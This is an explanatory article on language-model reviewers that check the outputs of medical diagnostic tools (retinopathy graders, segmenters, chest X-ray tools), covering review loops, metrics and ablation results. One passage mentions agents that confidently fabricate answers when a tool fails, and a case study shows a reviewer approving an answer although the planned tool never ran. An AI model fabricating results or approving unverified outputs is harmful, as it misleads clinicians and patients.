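# Using a large language model to review the outputs of diagnostic AI tools

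## Diagnostic tools, their outputs and the role of the reviewer

A growing number of medical AI systems combine several models. Specialist tools, each built for a single diagnostic task, analyse a scan or a photograph. A large language model, the planner, chooses which tools to run and in what order. In some of these systems, a language model then reviews the tools' outputs before a clinician sees them. That model is the reviewer, though papers also call it an evaluation agent, checker, critic or judge. It has to check whether each output is right, whether anything is missing, and whether the system carried out the planned steps.

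### What the tools return

Suppose a patient with diabetes comes to an eye clinic, and a technician takes a fundus photograph, a colour picture of the retina at the back of the eye. The picture includes the optic disc, which is the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the cup, which is a hollow in the middle of the disc. The referring doctor wants to know whether diabetes has damaged the retina (diabetic retinopathy) and whether the optic nerve shows signs of glaucoma, a disease that tends to enlarge the cup.

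A retinopathy grader can help with the first question. It is a classifier, a tool that returns a label or a probability for each of a fixed set of conditions. *EH-Benchmark* (Pan, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes one that gives a probability for each of five stages of the disease. For this photograph it might return 0.02, 0.05, 0.71, 0.18 and 0.04, from no retinopathy to the most severe stage, and software would normally report the middle stage because it has the highest probability. The five numbers don't show which part of the photograph produced them. A classifier also covers only the conditions on its list, so a photograph of a different disease still gets a score for each listed condition.

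A lesion detector returns a box around each suspected lesion, with a label and a confidence score, for instance "haemorrhage, 0.83", and the pixel coordinates of the box's corners. The detector that Pan and colleagues use detects haemorrhages, microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and two kinds of pale deposit or spot called hard and soft exudates. Anyone with the photograph can check a box against it. Missed lesions are harder to check for because the output doesn't include them.

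For the glaucoma question, the clinic needs a segmenter, which marks the pixels that belong to a structure or lesion. The marked area is called a mask. Here the segmenter produces one mask for the disc and one for the cup, and ordinary code then calculates the vertical cup-to-disc ratio by dividing the height of the cup by the height of the disc. If the disc is 200 pixels high and the cup is 90, the ratio is 0.45. A high ratio is a warning sign for glaucoma. Any error in the masks carries over into the ratio, but a language model that receives only "0.45" cannot check the masks.

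Other specialties use similar kinds of tools. *How Well Can Modern LLMs Act as Agent Cores in Radiology Environments?* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sorts radiology tools into ten categories. These include classifiers, detectors and segmenters, but also tools that calculate disease scores, write reports or propose treatment, so some outputs are free text.

### How a planner calls the tools, and why anyone added a reviewer

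The planner calls tools to analyse the photograph rather than analysing it itself. The system gives it a written description of what each tool does and what input it needs. To call a tool, the planner writes a structured request containing the tool's name and input, such as the photograph's file name. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the planner's context, the material the language model works from. Some planners write out the full sequence of calls at the start. Others choose each call after receiving the previous result. *Agentic Systems in Radiology* (Bluethgen, Van Veen and colleagues, 2025) traces this loop of reasoning, acting and observing to a method called ReAct. For the clinic's patient, a sensible plan would be to run the retinopathy grader, then the lesion detector, then the disc and cup segmenter.

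Nothing described so far checks that a result is right or that it reaches the right tool. A language model can plan a good sequence of tools and still fail to carry it out. In an updated edition of their benchmark, Zheng and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, with irrelevant tools mixed in with the useful ones. As the number of irrelevant tools grew, the model's tool sequences stayed fairly close to the reference sequences, but its execution completion rate fell from 0.856 to 0.425. The tools in this part of the benchmark were simulations that worked perfectly, so the losses came from how the model handled the chain, for example when it passed the wrong intermediate result to the next tool.

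Real tools add their own errors. *Meissa* (2026), which presents a medical agent model of the same name, includes a case where the agent had to answer a yes-or-no question about a pathology image. The agent asked a segmenter for "gastrointestinal tissue", got back a region of 121,312 pixels, and answered yes, but the correct answer was no. Bluethgen and colleagues list a related hazard, in which an agent misreads a failed CT tool's output as "no nodules". According to *EchoMERIT* (2026), which describes a system for heart ultrasound, agents without a dedicated verification layer "largely trust raw tool outputs".

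Many checks on a diagnostic tool's output don't need a language model. The critic in *DermAgent* (2026), a system for skin images, is a set of deterministic checks, which are fixed rules that ordinary code applies the same way every time. It flags a skin classifier's prediction when the similarity score falls below 90%, confirms that the tools essential to the question have run, and looks for disagreement between the top predictions of different tools. Engineers also had automatic quality control for masks before they used language models for it. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) surveys methods that estimate a mask's quality or flag failed cases.

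However, such methods tend to handle only one kind of output each. Zhang, Catalano and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Evidence Is Admissible*, point out that masks, boxes, reports and retrieved passages have no common measure of reliability, so no single confidence score can settle which to trust. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can examine all of them alongside the photograph and the doctor's question, and can state its objection in words that a planner can act on. But it is less consistent and takes more computing time. *EchoMERIT* criticises multi-agent reviewers for both problems, and its own system instead uses fixed code to check citations, formulas and guideline rules.

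### The three things under review

Pan and colleagues ask their reviewer to assess correctness, completeness and adherence to the planned workflow. Other systems divide the work differently, but these three criteria cover most of what a reviewer can usefully assess.

Correctness is whether an output is right. For example, the output is incorrect if the segmenter traces the cup too far out, so that the cup appears 140 pixels high and the ratio is 0.70, when a careful human tracing would give 0.45.

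Results are complete if they contain everything needed to answer the question. The doctor asked about retinopathy and glaucoma, so results with a retinopathy grade and a list of lesions but no cup-to-disc ratio are incomplete, however accurate the grade.

Workflow adherence is whether the system carried out the planned steps. The system fails this check if the plan called for the lesion detector and the log shows that the detector never ran, even if the grade is correct.

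Completeness and workflow adherence are easy to confuse. A reviewer judges completeness against the question and adherence against the plan. If the planner left out the segmenter, the system can follow its plan perfectly and still not answer the glaucoma question. Adherence is usually the easiest of the three to judge, because the reviewer only has to compare the plan with a log. Correctness is much harder, because the reviewer needs some evidence apart from the output itself, usually the image.

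### Silent failure

Some tool failures are obvious, such as a software crash or an empty mask. A silent failure is a wrong output that has the same format and precision as a right one. The 0.70 above is an example. It has two decimal places, as 0.45 does, and some patients do have a ratio of 0.70. Zhang and colleagues describe this failure in segmenters that draw a wrong contour on a low-contrast fundus photograph.

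Silent failure is also a concern in segmentation. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) links it to clinical images that differ from the training data, and notes that segmenters in use rarely come with quality control. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues, 2026) lists the risk among the reasons clinics make little use of automatic tools for outlining the hippocampus, a brain structure that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease.

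"Silent failure" has a second meaning in the literature on AI agents. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) uses it for a failure by the agent, in which a tool breaks and the language model confidently makes up an answer. Here the term refers only to the tool's output.

### Measuring the reviewer and the mask

Two rates measure how well a reviewer finds wrong outputs. The catch rate, or sensitivity, is the share of wrong outputs that it flags. The false-flag rate, or one minus specificity, is the share of correct outputs that it flags. Suppose the segmenter processes 100 photographs and gets 20 of them wrong. If the reviewer flags 16 of those 20, its catch rate is 80%. If it also flags 8 of the 80 correct results, its false-flag rate is 10%. Both rates are needed to judge a reviewer, because one that flags everything has a catch rate of 100% but also a false-flag rate of 100%.

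Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small vision-language model from 2025, to review disc and cup contours that three segmenters drew on 400 fundus photographs. They counted a result as wrong if its cup-to-disc ratio differed from the true value by more than 0.10. In eyes with glaucoma, the reviewer rejected 81% of the wrong results and 13% of the right ones. In eyes without glaucoma, it rejected 78% of the wrong results but also 24% of the right ones, which is a drawback in an otherwise useful filter for such a small model.

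Whether a mask is "wrong" depends on the measure and the cut-off. The most common measure is the Dice score, which expresses the overlap of two masks, A and B, as a number from 0 to 1:

Dice = 2 × (pixels in both A and B) / (pixels in A + pixels in B)

If an expert marks 1,000 pixels as cup, the tool marks 1,200, and the two masks share 880, the Dice score is (2 × 880) / (1,000 + 1,200), or 0.80. Identical masks score 1 and masks with no pixel in common score 0. Some papers instead report intersection over union, which divides the shared pixels by all the pixels in either mask. The same two masks score 0.67 on that measure, so readers need to know which one a paper uses.

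Researchers often set a minimum Dice score for an acceptable segmentation. *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts* (2026), a test of the general-purpose segmenter SAM on abdominal CT, counts any slice below 0.5 as a failure. Scores were lowest on slices where the spleen was barely visible or absent. With so few pixels to find, a small mistake can reduce the score to zero.

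A good Dice score does not guarantee a good measurement, either. In the earlier example, the cup is 90 pixels high in a disc of 200. If the tool stretches the cup to 112 pixels without changing its width, the Dice score for the cup is still about 0.89. But the ratio rises from 0.45 to 0.56, which counts as wrong under the cut-off that Zhang and colleagues chose.

Dice also requires a reference mask, normally drawn by hand by an expert. Developers have these masks when they test a system, but the reviewer must judge the contour on a new patient's photograph without one.

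### Two practices that look similar

Language models are commonly used in medicine to grade another model's prose, which is a different task from reviewing tool outputs. Bluethgen and colleagues mention language models that rate generated radiology reports, for instance by similarity to a reference report. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMA-Score, which breaks a generated report into parts and gives feedback on it. Given only the text, such a grader can detect that a report contradicts itself, but not that a ratio of 0.70 came from a badly drawn contour.

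Reviewing also differs from primary reading, in which the language model receives the photograph and names the disease itself. Pan and colleagues also tested this, and GPT-4.1 (released in April 2025) had an F1 score of 0.281 at naming eye diseases from images. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1, and both missed and wrong diagnoses lower it. A full system built around the same model scored 0.662, but it added specialist tools, retrieved medical text and a reviewer all at once, so the gap doesn't show how much the reviewer contributed. Newer models may read fundus photographs far better.

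Reviewing overlaps with reading when the reviewer can see the image, because it then has to do some of the reading itself. Still, judging whether a drawn contour follows a visible edge is a narrower task than finding a disease from scratch. *Verification Mirage* (2026) studies a task between these two, in which a model receives a question about a medical image and a proposed answer, and has to label the answer correct or incorrect. The model is reviewing an answer and has no mask or probabilities from a specialist tool to inspect.

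### Where the practice came from and how common it is

The reviewer derives most directly from general methods for language-model agents. Reflexion added self-critique, so that a model could improve its next attempt. In what Bluethgen and colleagues call the evaluator–optimizer pattern, one model drafts and another criticises, repeatedly, until the result is good enough. RadCouncil, an early use in radiology, applied this pattern to the written impression at the end of a report. Meanwhile, radiology AI was moving from single-purpose detectors to chains of steps that included error checking, according to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

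The wider field of medical agents is now large. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) maps 557 studies. A narrower scoping review, *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research*, includes 43 systems, most of them published in 2025, and classifies 18 as decision-support agents that combine imaging, structured data and text.

A separate language-model reviewer seems to be the less common design among systems that use diagnostic tools. Zhang and colleagues find that in most recent work the model that writes the answer also judges the tool outputs, so a wrong output can distort its judgment as well as its answer. *MEDVISTAGYM* (2026), for example, trains the answering model to assess what its tools return. Other systems assign the checking to a separate component. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe Radiologist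 Copilot, which pairs reporting tools with quality control, and MARCH, which produces CT reports using a hierarchy modelled on a hospital's resident, fellow and attending physician.

Few of these systems have been used with patients. Bluethgen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that agentic AI had not entered radiology practice. In an April 2026 survey of 223 studies, Xu and colleagues found no fully autonomous deployments, and most of the research they reviewed took place on benchmarks or in other controlled settings.

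## A review loop, step by step

Pan and colleagues published pseudocode for their eye-disease system that shows the review loop from the doctor's question to the final answer. The reviewer, called the Evaluation Agent, is a language model instructed to act as a senior ophthalmologist. The planner, called the Decision Agent, can call five tools: a retinopathy grader, a lesion detector, a segmenter for the optic disc and cup, a classifier for 18 eye conditions, and a segmenter for OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section. The system's language model is GPT-4.1.

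### One pass through the loop

The system starts with a question, any images that come with it, the list of tools and a memory for tool results. First, a retrieval agent searches a fixed list of ophthalmology web pages, and GPT-4.1 drafts a response from the passages it finds. The system does this once and reuses the retrieved background on every pass.

Then the loop begins. Each pass has five steps:

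1. The system picks a set of candidate tools, using the question, the tool list and the memory.
2. The Decision Agent writes the plan, which is an ordered list of tools to run. It also has the retrieved background to work from.
3. Software runs the tools in that order.
4. The system saves the results to memory and updates its record of the case.
5. The Evaluation Agent returns true-or-false verdicts on correctness, completeness and workflow adherence, plus written feedback.

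In the last step, the Evaluation Agent receives the question, the tool results, the candidate tools, the plan and the retrieved background. The pseudocode doesn't list the image among these inputs. If the code works the same way, the reviewer can only consider whether a cup-to-disc ratio is consistent with its other inputs. The system writes the final answer after the review, so nothing in the loop checks whether that answer reports the tool results faithfully.

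### What happens after each verdict

The algorithm checks workflow adherence first and uses the other two verdicts only if the system followed its plan. This gives four possible outcomes.

| Verdicts | What the system does next |
|---|---|
| Plan not followed, whatever the other verdicts | Starts a new pass from tool selection |
| Plan followed, results correct and complete | Writes the answer and stops |
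| Plan followed, results incorrect or incomplete, another useful tool available | Adds that tool to the plan and starts a new pass |
| Plan followed, results incorrect or incomplete, no other useful tool | Writes the answer anyway, under a notice that no tools are available |

In the last two rows, the system responds to an incorrect result as it does to an incomplete one, by looking for a tool that the plan left out. Pan and colleagues describe a verdict of "false" on any criterion as a sign that a tool is missing. This approach suits missing results. If the clinic's patient still has no cup-to-disc ratio, the reviewer can mark the results incomplete and the system can add the segmenter.

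The loop works less well when a result is wrong. Suppose the segmenter returns a wrong ratio of 0.70, and the reviewer rightly marks the results incorrect. The system could add the 18-condition classifier for a second opinion, but the algorithm has no step that removes the 0.70 from the results or reruns the segmenter in a different way. Rerunning it unchanged would normally produce the same mask. Once no useful tool remains, the system writes its answer from results the reviewer has just rejected. The notice above the answer mentions only the lack of tools, so a clinician would not learn from it that the reviewer had found an error.

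Some systems can also end the loop by referring the case. *RetinaGuard* (2026) describes a retinal screening system whose agent refers a case when the estimated risk exceeds a certified threshold. The system also refers photographs of very unusual quality before any diagnostic model runs. A separately trained image model, not a language model, provides the second check on the diagnosis.

The written description of the eye-disease system includes features that its pseudocode lacks. In the text, the loop stops when the results pass every check or the system reaches a preset retry limit, which Pan and colleagues don't specify. The pseudocode has no limit, so the system would run forever if the reviewer kept finding that it hadn't followed the plan. The system in the text can also stop to request more information from the patient or doctor, but the pseudocode has no branch for this. The text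 also describes retrying only the tools that need it, while the pseudocode goes back to tool selection and runs a whole new plan.

The design also has two smaller gaps. The system saves tool results to memory but not the reviewer's feedback, so the Decision Agent writes its next plan without access to the reviewer's objection to the last one. And when the system adds a missing tool to the plan, the next pass starts with a new plan that overwrites the addition. The working code may handle both, but a builder should still pass the feedback to the Decision Agent explicitly and cap the number of passes, since each extra pass gives the reviewer another chance to approve a wrong result. Someone also has to decide in advance what happens to a case that reaches the cap.

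### A case in which the tool never ran

Pan and colleagues print the full record of one question. The question asks for a key feature of pre-proliferative diabetic retinopathy, the stage before new blood vessels begin to grow, and comes with an image and five options. The correct option is intraretinal microvascular abnormalities (IRMA), which are abnormal small vessels within the retina.

The retrieval agent found the answer straight away. Its sources described venous beading (veins that look like strings of beads) and IRMA as features of this stage, so it chose IRMA and ruled out the other options.

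The Decision Agent still selected the retinopathy grader. Its stated reason was that the grader would help determine whether the image showed features such as venous beading and IRMA. But the grader only estimates the stage of disease, so it couldn't have identified either feature. It also didn't run, and its output is recorded as "NO Execution".

The Evaluation Agent marked the answer correct and complete anyway. It explained, closely following the retrieved text, that venous beading and IRMA are characteristic of this stage, while the growth of new vessels belongs to the next one.

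Both verdicts are right for this question, which a textbook can answer without the image. But the reviewer had no tool output to judge. The answer and the background given to the reviewer came from the same web pages, so their agreement is unsurprising. If the question had been whether this patient's photograph shows IRMA, the retrieved text could not have settled it. The workflow check is the step that should catch a missing run, and ordinary code can carry it out.

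### How much the reviewer helped

Pan and colleagues also ran an ablation, a test that compares versions of a system with and without certain parts. They used 806 multiple-choice questions based on more than 200 published case reports. Some questions are about particular features in the images, while others require the model to connect features with a disease or to reason about treatment and how a condition progresses. The table shows F1 scores, including results for the two language models on their own for comparison.

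| Version | Image features | Disease | Clinical decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.574 | 0.798 | 0.758 |
| With retrieval | 0.605 | 0.807 | 0.746 |
| With tools | 0.630 | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| With retrieval, tools and Decision Agent | 0.684 | 0.835 | 0.844 |
| With all of these and the Evaluation Agent | 0.700 | 0.885 | 0.919 |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 0.651 | 0.896 | 0.921 |

Adding the Evaluation Agent raised F1 by 0.016 on image features, 0.050 on disease and 0.075 on clinical decisions. Tools on their own lowered the score on disease questions from 0.798 to 0.753 in the table, which suggests why a reviewer might be useful. Pan and colleagues note that tools can introduce visual errors that mislead the later reasoning.

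The paper's headline gains are much larger, at 20% or more on most measures and up to 24.49%. These are relative improvements over GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, for the whole system, including retrieval, tools and planner. GPT-4o is also a weak baseline for a system that runs on GPT-4.1. Compared with GPT-4.1 alone, the full system scored 0.049 higher on image features and slightly lower on the other two types of question.

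The choice of baseline may also affect the gain attributed to the reviewer. Pan and colleagues describe the ablation as adding parts to GPT-4o, but the scores for the version with the Evaluation Agent are identical to those they report elsewhere for the full system on GPT-4.1. The earlier versions do appear to use GPT-4o. With retrieval alone, the score on clinical decisions was 0.746, close to GPT-4o's 0.758 and far below GPT-4.1's 0.921. If the final version switched to GPT-4.1 as well as adding the reviewer, much of the improvement could come from the better model.

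Even if every version used the same model, the final version may have benefited just from the extra attempts allowed by the reviewer's retry loop. Testing a version that retried as often without a reviewer would separate the effect of the review from that of the retries. The paper also gives no confidence intervals for these scores, and a difference of 0.016 could be due to a handful of questions.

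The case-report questions are also a poor test of whether a reviewer catches tool errors, because GPT-4.1 does very well on most of them without tools. The benchmark has about 26,000 other questions that depend much more on reading images, but the ablation of the reviewer doesn't cover them. On those questions, the full system identified types of lesion and eye structure with an F1 score of 0.787, against 0.069 for GPT-4.1 alone. But it answered only 48.0% of lesion-counting questions correctly, while DeepSeek-V3, a general language model from December 2024, managed 53.3% without the tools. The lesion detector should be well suited to counting lesions, but whether it miscounted or the planner used it badly, the reviewer didn't make up for it.

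Pan and colleagues did not measure the Evaluation Agent's catch rate or false-flag rate. They don't report how many tool outputs were wrong, how many the agent rejected, or how often a retry corrected a wrong answer. The final score could rise because the agent catches most tool errors, or because the extra attempts help even though it catches few.

### Reviewing the report, or settling disputes between tools

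A reviewer can also check the finished draft. *Medical AI Consensus* (Elboardy, Khoriba and Rashed, 2025) describes a radiology system with ten agents. One handles quality assurance by comparing the drafted report with the original images and the other agents' outputs, looking for unsupported findings and omissions. It can also consult a radiologist. This adds two things the eye-disease system lacks, a check on the final answer and a role for clinicians in the loop. But an error in a mask may already have spread through the report by the time the review starts.

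The same system also has a judge, which scores the final report for benchmarking but plays no part in producing it. Elboardy and colleagues propose testing the quality-assurance agent by planting errors and by comparing reports before and after its review, but their published results include neither test. They used GPT-4o on MRI scans of patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, and report an overall accuracy of 68.6%, as judged by a language model. That figure measures the whole pipeline, not how many errors the quality-assurance agent caught.

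In chest X-ray systems, several tools may report on the same finding, and the reviewer has to settle any disagreements between them. *CXRAgent* (Lou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has the planner do this itself. For each claim from a tool, the planner lists the evidence in the image for and against it, then rates its confidence in the claim as high, medium or low. In one case, a tool reported that the upper part of the right lung was over-expanded. The planner looked for the usual signs, such as a darker lung and a flattened diaphragm, found neither, and rated the claim as poorly supported.

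A low rating changes what the system does with the claim, unlike an "incorrect" verdict in the eye-disease system. The planner doesn't use the claim directly in its diagnosis and tries a similar tool with a different underlying design. If doubt remains, it writes a cautious report that points out the discrepancy to the radiologist.

Lou and colleagues tested the reviewer on CheXbench, a set of chest X-ray questions. Their comparison is cleaner because it uses the same language model with and without the reviewer. Adding the reviewer to the tools raised average accuracy from 60.5% to 64.3% with GPT-4o, and from 63.0% to 65.4% with Qwen-VL-Max, a vision-language model from Alibaba. The benefit varied by task. On questions about which view an X-ray showed, the tools lowered Qwen-VL-Max's accuracy from 86.6% to 83.6%, and the reviewer brought it back to 86.6%. The tools lowered GPT-4o's accuracy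 on these questions from 79.0% to 72.7%, and the reviewer raised it by only 0.6 points.

In a harder test, the system received four conflicting claims about an X-ray, presented as if they came from four tools. Only one claim was correct. The reviewer improved accuracy by just 1.9 to 5.7 percentage points. On one of the two image collections, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 25.6% to 27.7%, compared with 25% for picking a claim at random.

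The medium rating is another weak point. Lou and colleagues describe a failure in which a tool reported small amounts of fluid around both lungs. The reviewer called the claim "plausible but less definitive", and the final report put the fluid in the wrong place.

When tools disagree, *RadAgents* (2025) instead has a component called the Synthesizer retrieve similar past X-rays with their reports and use them to decide. In one example, the segmenter successfully outlined a patient's trachea, or windpipe, but the rule that interpreted its position wrongly returned "midline". The Synthesizer checked this with a vision-language model, which reported a shift to the right. It then retrieved three similar cases, two of which had the same shift, and corrected the answer.

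Other patients' X-rays are only indirect evidence about this patient's trachea, and they can mislead. In a pilot that retrieved three past studies for each of 100 cases, 62% of the retrieved studies improved the answer and 14% made it worse. Retrieval still raised the system's accuracy from 66.9% to 73.6% on ChestAgentBench, a set of 2,500 chest X-ray questions, with the system running on an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, a model from 2025.

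The Synthesizer resolved many more conflicts with a larger language model. In a separate test with 38 conflicts, it resolved 10 with the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, 17 with the 8-billion version and 23 with the 30-billion version. Today's largest models may well do better. But a disagreement still has to trigger the process, so if the segmenter and the model that checks it make the same mistake, the Synthesizer has no conflict to resolve. It also can't send corrections back to the tools. When it recognises a bad mask, it can give the mask less weight but can't have the segmenter redraw it.

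## Deciding what the reviewer sees and keeping it apart from the model that answers

The material a reviewer receives limits which errors it can find, and the reviewers described so far receive different material. The eye-disease system apparently gives its Evaluation Agent no photograph, while the quality-assurance agent in the glioblastoma system compares a draft report with the original scans. A builder also has to decide whether the reviewer works inside the context of the model that writes the answer, as in most recent systems, or outside it.

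### Numbers, the photograph or a drawn contour

Suppose the segmenter returns a cup-to-disc ratio of 0.50 for the clinic's patient. A reviewer that receives only this number can check whether it is plausible. It would reject a ratio of 1.30, because the cup lies inside the disc, and it would notice the disagreement if a second segmenter had returned 0.75. It could also object if a draft report called 0.50 a warning sign, since *REFUGE2 Challenge* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) associates ratios above 0.7 with a higher risk of glaucoma. But if 0.50 is a silent failure, the reviewer can't detect that from the number alone.

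If the reviewer also sees the photograph, it can estimate the cup-to-disc ratio itself and compare that with the segmenter's value. It is then acting as a second reader, and its estimate may be worse than the segmenter's. A disagreement between them also doesn't show where the segmenter put the edge of the cup. Drawing the segmenter's contour on the photograph lets the reviewer check that edge directly.

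| The reviewer receives | What it can detect | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and labels | Impossible values, disagreements between tools, absent results | A wrong value within the normal range |
| Numbers, labels and the photograph | Also a value far from its own estimate, or an obvious lesion that no tool reported | A moderate error, or the place where a mask went wrong |
| The photograph, plus a copy with the output drawn on it | Also a contour on the wrong edge, or a box around normal retina | An error at an edge too faint for the model to make out |

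Drawing only works for outputs that have a location. The retinopathy grader's five probabilities don't.

*When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026) tests text-only review outside medicine, using scientific papers in which a figure contradicts the text. In 20 manuscripts the evidence was only in the drawing, for example in the height of a bar. Text-only reviewers diagnosed the contradiction in none of 120 reviews. Giving reviewers the rendered pages raised the rate to 1.7%, and telling them which figure to look at raised it to 15.8%. So supplying an image may achieve little unless the instruction also specifies what to check, such as the inner contour and the edge of the cup. Across the study, 36.0% of text-only reviews asserted a contradiction, but only 2.2% diagnosed the real one.

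A small medical test supports the same conclusion. In *Harnessing Medical Visual-Language Models with Agentic Evidence Management* (2026), a critic had to pick the correct answer from pairs of answers about polyp images. Given only the text of the answers, it chose correctly in 15 of 27 pairs (55.6%), about what guessing would achieve.

The best way to draw an output is less clear. The same paper gives GPT-5.6, a 2026 model, the same masks in different forms and measures how accurately it answers questions. Replacing a coloured overlay with calipers, which mark measurements, raised accuracy by 14.7 percentage points on a set of chest X-rays but lowered it by 6.0 points on the polyp images. A builder therefore has to test the drawing style on the images the system will handle.

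Showing the reviewer where to look may not help much by itself. *Verification Mirage* tested small open-weight models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, on questions where an expert had marked the relevant region with a box. Drawing the box on the image reduced the models' acceptance of wrong answers by 7.6 points and of right answers by 6.4, a difference well within the margin of error. Cropping the image to the box reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 13.7 points but of right answers by 23.8.

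Giving the models the one fact that settles the question worked better. In another of the paper's experiments, five models had to check whether the centre of a box was, for instance, left or right of the middle of the image. They were correct in 48.3% of attempts with no extra information, 57.3% when given the horizontal position, and 44.3% when given the vertical position, which was accurate but irrelevant to the question. For a cup-to-disc ratio, the equivalent would be to mark the four points that determine it (the top and bottom of the cup and of the disc) so the reviewer can check each one against the photograph.

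### Tool cards, a Checker and a Solver

Zhang and colleagues built a system around what the reviewer receives and where it works. They call the reviewer the Checker and the answering model the Solver.

Each tool's result goes onto a tool card, which must include both the finding and the material behind it. For glaucoma, three segmenters each outline the disc and cup, so every patient has three cards, each with a contour drawn on the photograph and the resulting ratio. For chest X-rays, a card holds a generated report, a set of findings or similar past cases. For written medical questions, it quotes a retrieved passage word for word.

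The Checker receives the original photograph and all the cards. It compares each card with the photograph and with the other cards, then decides which to admit. If one card gives 0.45 and another 0.70, the Checker checks those values against the photograph. It relies on the photograph rather than on agreement between cards because two tools can make the same mistake. The Checker doesn't receive the Solver's reasoning or tentative diagnosis, so it can't favour cards that support a conclusion the Solver has already reached.

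The Solver then receives the photograph and the admitted cards. It answers eight times, and the majority answer becomes the diagnosis. None of the models needs extra training.

A rejected card never reaches the model that writes the answer, unlike a rejected result in the eye-disease system. If the Checker rejects all three cards, the Solver works from the photograph alone. A clinic would also want the report to record that the measurement failed, because a reader could otherwise assume the ratio was measured and normal.

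### Why a tool can leave a model worse off

A doctor who distrusts a ratio can put it aside and judge from the photograph, but a language model generates its answer from everything in its context, including numbers it has been told to ignore. Zhang and colleagues call it "evidence hijacking" when a wrong tool output overrides a judgment that the model would otherwise have got right.

Classical information theory doesn't explain this well. Software computes the mask from the photograph, so the mask can't contain anything about the patient that the photograph lacks, and it would make no difference to an observer with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) instead measures how much information an observer with limited computing power can use. Its example is an encrypted message, which in principle holds the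 same information as the original text but is almost useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. A segmenter can help a language model in a similar way, by turning something hard to extract from the pixels into a simple number.

In this theory, an input can never have negative value if the observer can always make the prediction it would have made without that input. Xu and colleagues call this optional ignorance. A model in training can learn to ignore an input by setting the weights on it to zero. But Zhang and colleagues argue that the Solver lacks this option because it is frozen, meaning that its weights no longer change.

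They measure the usable information in a set of cards, A, as follows:

v(A) = log q(y | x, A) − log q(y | x)

Here x is the photograph, y is the correct diagnosis, and q is the probability the Solver gives that diagnosis, with the cards in the first term and without them in the second. Suppose an eye has no glaucoma, and the Solver gives "no glaucoma" a probability of 0.80 from the photograph alone. If a card with a badly drawn cup lowers this to 0.30, the card's usable information is log 0.30 − log 0.80, or −0.98 using natural logarithms. A good card that raised the probability from 0.80 to 0.90 would have a value of +0.12. One such bad card outweighs eight good ones, so a tool that is usually right can still have a negative average value.

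A Checker outside the Solver restores the option to ignore cards. The best possible Checker does at least as well as admitting every card or admitting none, since it could follow either policy. A real Checker could do worse than both by rejecting good cards and admitting bad ones.

"Cannot ignore" also doesn't hold in every case. *ToolGate* (2026) examines how tool calls affect Qwen3-VL-30B, a larger model from 2025, on general images. In 309 calls, the model had the right answer beforehand and the tool output was wrong. The model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of these calls (13.9%) and kept its correct answer in the rest. Another vision-language model judged which outputs were wrong, so these figures are approximate.

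### The results on glaucoma

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 400 fundus photographs, using Qwen3-VL-8B as both Checker and Solver. When the Solver received all three cards for every patient, it got wrong 178 cases (44.5%) that it had got right without cards.

But including all the cards hardly changed the main score, balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on eyes with glaucoma and the accuracy on eyes without it. Balanced accuracy was 0.636 with no cards, 0.627 with all of them, and 0.730 when the Checker chose the cards.

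The mix of patients explains how 178 new errors can have so little effect. According to Fang and colleagues, the dataset has 80 eyes with glaucoma and 320 without. Each group contributes half of the balanced accuracy, so one correct answer on an eye with glaucoma counts as much as four on eyes without it. At least 98 of the 178 flips must have been in eyes without glaucoma, since there were only 80 of the others. Zhang and colleagues don't give the full breakdown, but these invented counts fit their figures:

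| Cards given to the Solver | Correct with glaucoma (of 80) | Correct without glaucoma (of 320) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 303 | 0.636 |
| All three | 69 | 125 | 0.627 |

In this example, the cards make the Solver diagnose glaucoma far more often. It loses 178 correct answers on eyes without the disease and gains 43 on eyes with it. The two changes almost cancel out, but ordinary accuracy would fall from 82% to less than 50%. A screening clinic, where most patients don't have glaucoma, would notice the false alarms immediately. Anyone comparing systems like this should ask for the accuracy in each group and the number of flips in each direction.

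The harm grew with the number of wrong cards, again using the 0.10 cut-off to decide which cards were wrong. When all cards were admitted, ordinary accuracy was 83% with no wrong cards, 61% with one, and below 50% with two or three. Every patient had three cards, so context length can't explain the drop. With the Checker, accuracy stayed within 7 points of the no-cards level however many cards were wrong, and it was higher than under either of the other policies when all three cards were right.

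The Checker gives each card a score, and its AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct card scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. The table lists results for eyes with glaucoma first, then for eyes without it. The admission rates in the table's first row follow from the rejection rates given earlier.

| The Checker receives | AUROC | Correct cards admitted | Wrong cards admitted |
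|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph and cards | 0.93 / 0.85 | 87% / 76% | 19% / 22% |
| Cards only | 0.87 / 0.81 | 83% / 74% | 27% / 31% |

In the "cards only" condition, the Checker still sees the photograph, with the contour drawn on it. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of adding a clean copy, in which no line covers the edge that the Checker has to judge. That benefit is real but modest. The experiment doesn't show how well the Checker would do with the ratios alone.

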